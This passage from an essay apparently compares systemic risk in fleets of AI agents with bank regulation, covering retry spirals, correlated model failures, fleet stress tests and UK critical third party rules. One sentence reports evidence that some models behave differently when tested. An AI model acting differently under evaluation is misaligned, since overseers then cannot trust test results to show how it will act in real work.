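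| Trading halt | A pause for all agents when requests to a shared service jump | On the open internet, nobody can pause them all |

The tools for banks depend on a fairly short list of institutions that regulators know by name. Unlike a new bank, a new agent doesn't need a licence, and most agents are not on any register. Agents also have no capital that a regulator could require them to increase. A surcharge based on size would make little sense, because almost every agent is negligible on its own. Adrian and Brunnermeier's point about small funds fits agents better, since copies of one model are dangerous mainly when many of them act alike.

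Agents can still cause something like the spiral of sales. If an overloaded server rejects their requests and they immediately try again, the retries add to the load and can lead to more rejections.

Wagner's trade-off also applies when an operator has two models with different weaknesses. If every agent consults both models and combines their answers in the same way, each agent may make fewer mistakes, but all of them will tend to make the same ones. If half the agents use one model and half use the other, mistakes may be more common, but half the fleet is more likely to keep working when one model fails. Splitting the fleet this way is better only if losing all of it at once is much worse than losing half, as the calculation with k shows for banks.

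A fleet of agents is easier to test than a banking system. Regulators can't copy a country's banks and put the copies through a crash, but an operator can run the same fleet through an outage a hundred times with different settings. The results will be useful only if the agents act as they would in real work, and Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests.

A regulator that wants only a few companies to oversee could supervise the ones that provide the models. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a technology supplier to the financial sector as a critical third party if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. The Bank of England then oversees that supplier. Parliament's Treasury Committee wants the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. When Breeden replied in April, the government had not designated any.

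Even if a supplier were designated, the regime would cover only the failure or disruption of its services. It would not cover a model that worked perfectly but led a thousand traders to sell the same asset.
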